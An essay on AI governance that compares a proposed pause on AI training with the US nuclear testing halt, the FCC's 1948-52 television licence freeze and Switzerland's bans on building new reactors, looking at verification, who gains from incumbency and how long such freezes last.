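In 2020, officials in the first Trump administration discussed conducting a nuclear test, partly as a bargaining tool in arms talks with Russia and China. In 2024, a former Trump official argued in print that the United States should test new weapons to keep a technical lead over both countries.

On October 30, 2025, President Trump announced that he had directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Energy Department, not the Department of War, is responsible for testing warheads. Some people thought he meant explosions and others thought he meant missiles, and statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not settle which he meant. Two weeks after the announcement, according to FCNL (2025), a Quaker lobbying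 group, the United States cast the only vote against a United Nations resolution calling for the treaty to take effect.

Trump's stated reason was that other countries were testing. The American government says that China set off a small test explosion on June 22, 2020, inside a large underground cavity to hide it, since a cavity weakens the vibrations that reach distant instruments. Sama News' *ترامب يدرس استئناف التجارب النووية الأمريكية* (2026), relaying The New York Times, reports that the treaty organization detected no explosion that day and that American intelligence agencies disagree about the claim. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the group's head, Daryl Kimball, calls the seismic data inconclusive. China and Russia deny the accusations.

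In March 2026, State Department official Thomas DiNanno told senators that the government had made no decision about any testing program. He did not rule out underground explosions and said rivals' tests put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage", according to Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026). The April budget request had no line for nuclear tests, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). In June, a Senate committee asked NNSA for a briefing on how ready it was to conduct a nuclear test.

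By the autumn the United States was working on detection as well. It set off ordinary explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how a muffled nuclear blast registers on seismometers and other sensors (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). It was also pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns about a new arms race*). Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They gave no timetable, and their declaration announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

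As of mid-November 2026, more than a year after Trump's order, the United States had still not carried out a test. Russia had just repeated that it would respond to any test with one of its own. Floyd warns that one test by a major power would probably lead others to follow.

In the public debate, advocates of testing mostly point to what rivals may be doing, and seldom claim that American weapons have stopped working. A pause on AI training could face similar pressure even if every customer were satisfied with the service, because an accusation of cheating is easy to make and hard to disprove.

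### Which conditions carry over to AI

The halt suited the armed forces for several reasons, and AI developers share only some of them.

**Rivals stopped too.** The United States could stop almost four years before China because it had done so much more testing. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025), in *Experts*, say that a return to tests would mainly help other countries catch up, so the leader gains from the freeze. An American AI lead of four to eight months would not be enough to let the United States stop first. A universal pause could meet the condition that rivals stop too, but no competitor joined OpenAI's or Anthropic's pauses in 2026. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, which falls far short of an agreement to stop.

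**A large nuclear test is hard to hide.** The monitoring network was designed to detect explosions of 1,000 tons and now detects 500, while full-scale tests have not become smaller. In AI, efficiency gains shrink the training run that inspectors have to find, and verification of training limits has barely been tried outside the laboratory. Cheating also gains more in AI. A country can learn something about its existing weapons from an explosion too small to detect, but could hardly prove a new hydrogen bomb that way, whereas a small hidden training run might eventually produce a model better than any on sale.

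A nuclear deterrent does not need to improve every year. A country deters attack if enough of its warheads would survive to strike back, and those warheads could still destroy a city after a rival built a better bomb. Rivals can weaken a deterrent with missile defenses or more accurate weapons, but this takes years. Some uses of AI, such as drafting memos, also don't need regular improvement, but cyber defense and selling AI do because both depend on keeping up with rivals.

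**Nobody's income depended on new designs.** The government was the only customer for warheads, and it paid the laboratories to do stewardship instead of testing. Their scientists kept their jobs and got new machines. AI developers, by contrast, owe hundreds of billions of dollars for chips, which they expect to pay for with revenue from better models. A government could similarly pay their researchers to do safety work during a pause, but it is hard to imagine a government taking over Anthropic's contracts.

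A country would also need time to resume nuclear testing. The United States aims to be ready to test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential order. A 2012 study by the National Academies of Sciences found that safety and environmental rules account for more of the delay than the technical work, and a president could waive those rules by declaring an emergency. Even then, engineers would have to prepare a site, and other governments might notice. Satellite images have already shown Russia expanding its Arctic test site. By contrast, an AI developer that still had chips suitable for training could restart the day a pause ended.

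## The American freeze on new television stations and the Swiss ban on new reactors

Governments have also frozen technologies that households use every day without cutting off existing service. From September 1948 to July 1952, the United States granted no new television licenses, while licensed stations kept broadcasting to a fast-growing audience. Switzerland has banned new nuclear power plants since 2018 but lets its existing reactors run for as long as they are safe.

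### A six-month freeze that lasted 45 months

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, had let television stations crowd together. Most early stations were in major cities, where the audience was, and their overlapping signals put static on viewers' screens, according to *Growth of the Television Broadcasting Industry*. Television also had only 12 channels, all in the very high frequency (VHF) band, and more than 700 applications were pending. On September 30, 1948, the FCC stopped processing them. It expected the freeze to last about six months, according to Broadcast Pioneers of Colorado's *The TV Freeze*.

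The commission took 45 months. It was drawing up a national table that assigned channels to each city, and applicants and broadcasters challenged the table's details, the plan to reserve channels for educational stations and even the commission's authority to issue such a table. In June 1951 the commission considered reopening applications for part of the spectrum but gave up because of the objections, according to Television Digest (1951), a trade newsletter. A dispute over color television also took up much of its time. Early in 1951 the FCC's chairman, Wayne Coy, had hoped to end the freeze before its third anniversary unless rearmament used up the materials for building stations, Broadcasting Telecasting (1951) reported, but it ended nine months after that anniversary.

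The companies waiting for licenses eventually let the commission choose almost any procedure it wanted, and it took their evidence in writing. In April 1952 the FCC adopted its *Sixth Report and Order*, which opened the ultra-high frequency (UHF) band from 470 to 890 megahertz. At 6 megahertz per channel, that added 70 channels to the original 12. The commission also moved dozens of existing stations to other channels to reduce interference and reserved educational channels in hundreds of communities, according to TV Technology's *Fifty Years Of UHF TV*. The freeze lasted far too long, but it produced the intended plan.

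### How the audience grew

The number of American households with a television rose from about 1 million at the start of 1949 to about 15 million at the start of 1952, or from roughly one household in fifty to one in three. The number grew by a factor of about two and a half each year.

This is encouraging for supporters of a training-only pause, who need people to keep finding uses for existing models. If AI use grew at that rate during a pause that freed half of all compute, customers would fill the idle chips in about nine months. But television had far more room to spread than AI has now, and the FCC froze only the number of broadcasters. Networks still made better programs every year, and manufacturers sold bigger and cheaper sets.

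Even the number of stations on the air kept rising for a while after the freeze began, because owners who already had permission to broadcast could finish building their stations. Broadcast Pioneers of Colorado says 108 stations were on the air at the start, but that is closer to the number that had permission, many of which were still under construction.

Models that developers have trained but not yet released are the nearest equivalent in AI. If a pause let developers release them, customers would still get some upgrades after training stopped.

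### Who gained and who lost

The stations that already had licenses gained most. By 1952 there were about 140,000 television households for each of the 108 stations, and no new station could compete for them. New York and Los Angeles had seven stations each, but most other major cities had one or two, so a local advertiser often had no choice of station.

The two strongest networks, NBC and CBS, gained as well. A station with no local competitor could choose the most popular programs from every network, and most of those came from NBC and CBS. The smaller networks, ABC and DuMont, struggled to get on the air in many cities. DuMont gave up its network in the mid-1950s. The freeze was probably only part of the cause, because DuMont was short of money for other reasons too.

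In 1951 the FCC let existing stations extend their reach by raising their transmitting power, but insisted that the increases were temporary and would not affect the final rules. Commissioner Robert Jones dissented, saying that after three years "the first to benefit are the existing stations", according to Television Digest. An AI pause that allowed post-training would also favor incumbents, because a company can only improve a model it already has. Several written pause plans already risk protecting incumbents, and allowing upgrades would add to their advantage.

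The freeze hurt applicants for new stations and people in cities without one. Denver was the largest of these cities, and Colorado's senator Edwin Johnson pressed the commission to end the freeze. Denver's KFEL went on the air on July 18, 1952, a week after getting its license, and three more stations there followed within two years. Until then, the promise that existing stations would stay on the air had not helped Denver. A training-only pause would similarly do little for someone whose language or profession today's models handle badly.

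The existing stations' advantage also outlasted the freeze. Nearly all the sets that Americans had bought by 1952 could receive only the old VHF channels, while many of the new stations were on UHF. Television Digest reported that witnesses had warned the commission that UHF stations would struggle to survive until enough households had sets that could receive both. Many UHF stations did fail in the 1950s, and manufacturers did not have to build both kinds of tuner into every new set until 1964.

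Businesses could become tied to AI suppliers in the same way during a long pause. An insurer that had spent five years fitting its claims system to one company's model would not switch to a newcomer's model as soon as the pause ended, even if the new model were somewhat better.

### The first Swiss freeze

In September 1990, Swiss voters approved a ten-year halt to building nuclear power plants. On the same day they rejected a proposal to phase out the existing ones.

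As the halt neared its end, campaigners proposed an initiative, MoratoriumPlus, that would have extended it by ten years and barred operators from raising the output of existing reactors. Running a reactor for more than 40 years would have required a decision that voters could challenge. A companion initiative would have closed three of the country's five reactors within two years of the vote and the other two after 30 years of operation.

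The Swiss Federal Council opposed both measures. In its *Botschaft zu den Volksinitiativen «MoratoriumPlus»* (2001), it told parliament that another ten years without new plants would probably have no significant effect on the economy, but that closing the existing plants would do noticeable harm. Supporters of a training-only pause make much the same distinction, and it is more persuasive coming from a government that wanted neither measure.

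The government's optimism about a halt owed much to electricity from neighboring countries. Domestic power stations had failed to meet demand in seven of the previous ten winters, and Swiss companies covered the gap with rights to 2,155 megawatts from French nuclear plants, about six times the capacity of Mühleberg, the smallest Swiss plant. Switzerland could comfortably stop building reactors because France had built so many. A unilateral AI pause would be similar, since customers could buy from a country that had not joined, but a universal pause would leave no such country.

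Voters rejected both initiatives in 2003.

### What the 2017 vote stopped

After the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, the Federal Council decided that Switzerland should build no more reactors. Parliament wrote this into an energy law, voters approved it in May 2017, and it took effect in January 2018.

The law bans framework permits, the political approval that any new plant needs before its builder can seek other permits. UVEK's *Indirekter Gegenvorschlag (Änderung des Kernenergiegesetzes) zur Volksinitiative «Jederzeit Strom für alle»* (2024), a report by the federal energy department, explains that the ban also covers fundamental renewals of existing plants, such as replacing the reactor pressure vessel, the steel container around the core, to make a plant last much longer. Ordinary repairs and safety improvements can continue. The department thinks that replacing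 the vessel would be impossible or uneconomic anyway, so this part of the ban has cost operators little. Writers of an AI pause would have to draw a similar line between repair and renewal, but the renewals they ruled out might be worth a great deal.

### Old reactors and cheap electricity

Switzerland's five reactors started up between 1969 and 1984. One of them, Mühleberg, closed in December 2019 after 47 years because its owner, the utility BKW, had decided that further investment in the plant would not pay. The ban did not require the closure.

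The other four reactors have no expiry date on their licenses. They supply about a third of the country's electricity, according to World Nuclear News' *Swiss citizens may get to vote on construction of new reactors* (2026). The share was 35.3 percent in 1999. Infobae's *Suiza votará en referéndum si levanta el veto a nuevas centrales nucleares* (2026) gives 32 percent for 2023, and Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026) now puts it at just under 30 percent. Mühleberg's closure explains some of the fall, since the plant produced about 3 terawatt-hours a year, roughly a twentieth of Swiss generation. Growth in solar power explains some of the rest.

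All four reactors are more than 40 years old, but they still produce electricity cheaply. UVEK puts their cost at 4 to 5.5 Rappen (hundredths of a franc) per kilowatt-hour and estimates that running them for 60 years would add at most one Rappen to that. The department's report gives no total for this upkeep, but at the 23 terawatt-hours they produced in 2022, one Rappen per kilowatt-hour would come to 230 million francs a year.

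Even then the existing reactors' electricity would cost at most 6.5 Rappen per kilowatt-hour, while UVEK expects a new plant to produce at 7 to 12. UVEK's range may be too low, because recent reactors in Finland and France cost about 11 billion and 13 billion euros. So as long as the old reactors last, the ban on new ones probably does not raise anyone's electricity bill.

Slow growth in demand made the Swiss ban easier to live with. From 2000 to 2023 the Swiss population grew by almost 24 percent, but electricity use rose by only 7.1 percent because each person used less. American television grew much more than that in a few months.

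### What a construction ban does to skills

Switzerland has no project for a new plant, and UVEK assumes that it also lacks the specialists to design, build and run one. The ban discourages many students from entering the field. Research programs on nuclear safety still attract some, but too few to supply the industry. The shortage also affects existing plants, which need the same kind of specialists to keep running as they age.

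It also makes the freeze slow to reverse. A new Swiss plant could take up to two decades from proposal to operation. If voters lifted the ban in February 2027 and someone proposed a plant immediately, it might not open until 2047. The youngest reactor, Leibstadt, started in 1984 and would turn 60 in 2044. On that schedule, every existing reactor would be past 60 before the first replacement opened, even though the ban would have lasted only nine years.

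An AI developer could restart much sooner than a reactor builder, because a training run takes months and doesn't involve building a plant. But it would still need people who know how to train a frontier model, and during a pause some engineers would leave the field and students would choose other work. Losing these people would affect the developer even before the pause ended, because fixing a fault in an existing model through further training takes many of the same skills.

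### The attempt to lift the ban

Campaigners for nuclear power submitted an initiative called "Stop the Blackout" in February 2024. The government rejected its wording but proposed repealing the ban by ordinary law, arguing that the case for the ban had weakened since 2017. Switzerland had since committed to net-zero emissions by 2050, which ruled out the gas plants it had once planned as a substitute, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made imported energy look less dependable.

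The Swiss parliament approved the repeal of the ban in June 2026 (Dönmez, 2026, *Swiss parliament backs lifting ban on new nuclear power plants*). Opponents needed 50,000 signatures to force a popular vote and collected more than 131,800. The vote is on February 28, 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power, foie gras and naturalisation*. In a 2024 online poll, 53 percent of respondents supported lifting the ban.

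A vote to repeal the ban would not by itself produce a reactor. The Liberal party (FDP), which is campaigning for repeal, says voters would also have the final say on any particular project, according to cash.ch's *FDP lanciert Ja-Kampagne zum Kernenergiegesetz*.

The debate over repealing the ban is mostly about winter electricity supply. Last winter Switzerland had to import about 6.8 terawatt-hours of electricity, a fifth of what it used in those months. Supporters of repeal say that nuclear plants produce steadily when solar panels don't, and that the gap will widen as old reactors close. Opponents answer that solar power is catching up, having produced more than 2 terawatt-hours last winter.

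Opponents also fear that repeal would draw money away from solar power. Priska Wismer-Felder, a Centre Party politician, told Le News that the country can spend each franc only once. Supporters of solar power therefore have a stake in the ban, whatever they think about reactor safety. Existing reactor operators have mixed interests. Their association, swissnuclear (2025), welcomed the repeal as a first step but also wanted the bill to include better terms for running the old plants. An AI pause would probably gain defenders over the years too, such as consultants who specialize in frozen models or incumbents who have come to like the lack of competition.

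### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Electricity from a reactor built in 1969 is the same as electricity from a new one, so a Swiss factory has no reason to drop a supplier because its plant is old. But an AI model competes with newer ones, and if Morningstar's figures on the price of processing text with AI are even roughly right, a developer that paused alone would lose much of its pricing power within a year. The Swiss reactors could therefore earn enough to cover their upkeep, while a frozen model might not.

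However, reactors wear out in ways that software can't fix, such as the aging of the pressure vessel, while a frozen model only goes out of date, and better software can make up for some of that.

The television industry also had no debts like those behind AI data centers. Set manufacturers could sell millions of sets to people within range of existing stations, so they did not need new stations to repay their lenders. Swiss utilities had finished building their reactors years before the 2017 vote. But Anthropic and the chip makers have signed contracts they can comfortably honor only if sales keep growing. The two freezes are therefore good evidence of how a pause would affect users, but poor evidence of how it would affect lenders.

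Foreign competition also mattered less in these cases than it would in an AI pause. No Canadian broadcaster could have taken over the Chicago audience during the freeze, and Swiss utilities were glad that France kept its reactors running. An American pause on AI training would leave foreign developers free to win customers or gain a military advantage.

### Do pauses tend to be extended?

Some critics argue that a temporary AI pause would probably become permanent. Nobody knows how to prove that a new AI system is safe, so a government that demanded proof before restarting might wait for decades. Meanwhile, chips would pile up, and the jump in capability at the restart would look more dangerous every year, so each extension would make the next one more likely. Germany is a precedent. Its government ordered its older reactors shut for three months after Fukushima, and the country eventually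 closed all its reactors.

| Freeze | Planned length | Actual length | What it took to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American television licenses, 1948 | About 6 months | 45 months | The FCC had to finish a national plan |
| Swiss reactor construction, 1990 | 10 years | 10 years | Nothing; it expired |
| Older German reactors, 2011 | 3 months | Permanent | A decision to restart them, which never came |
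| Swiss reactor construction, 2018 | No end date | Still in force | Repeal, which voters may block |

The table partly supports the critics, but it also suggests a reply. The Swiss halt of 1990 ended on time because those who wanted to keep it had to win another vote, and they lost. Under the present ban, the burden is on those who want to end it. The FCC freeze was between the two, because it could end only when the commission finished its work, and anyone with an objection could delay that. Four cases are too few to prove much, but they suggest that the length of a pause depends a good deal on who has to act for it to end.

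Finke's proposed AI agreement follows the 1990 pattern and would lapse after five years unless its members agreed to extend it. Supporters of a long pause may object that a deadline can pass before anyone has solved the problem that justified the pause. They could point out that the FCC was right to extend its freeze past six months, because ending it then would have meant licensing hundreds of stations that interfered with one another. But the FCC's engineers could measure interference and tell when they had reduced it. AI safety researchers have no agreed measurement of that kind, which makes a condition for ending a pause harder to meet and easier to dispute.

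Ending a freeze does not guarantee that anything new arrives, either. The first Swiss halt expired in 2000, but utilities did not apply to build new plants until 2008, and the Fukushima accident stopped those applications before the government had approved any. No new Swiss reactor has started since 1984. AI developers would be in much more of a hurry, because they would have chips to pay for and their competitors could restart on the same day.
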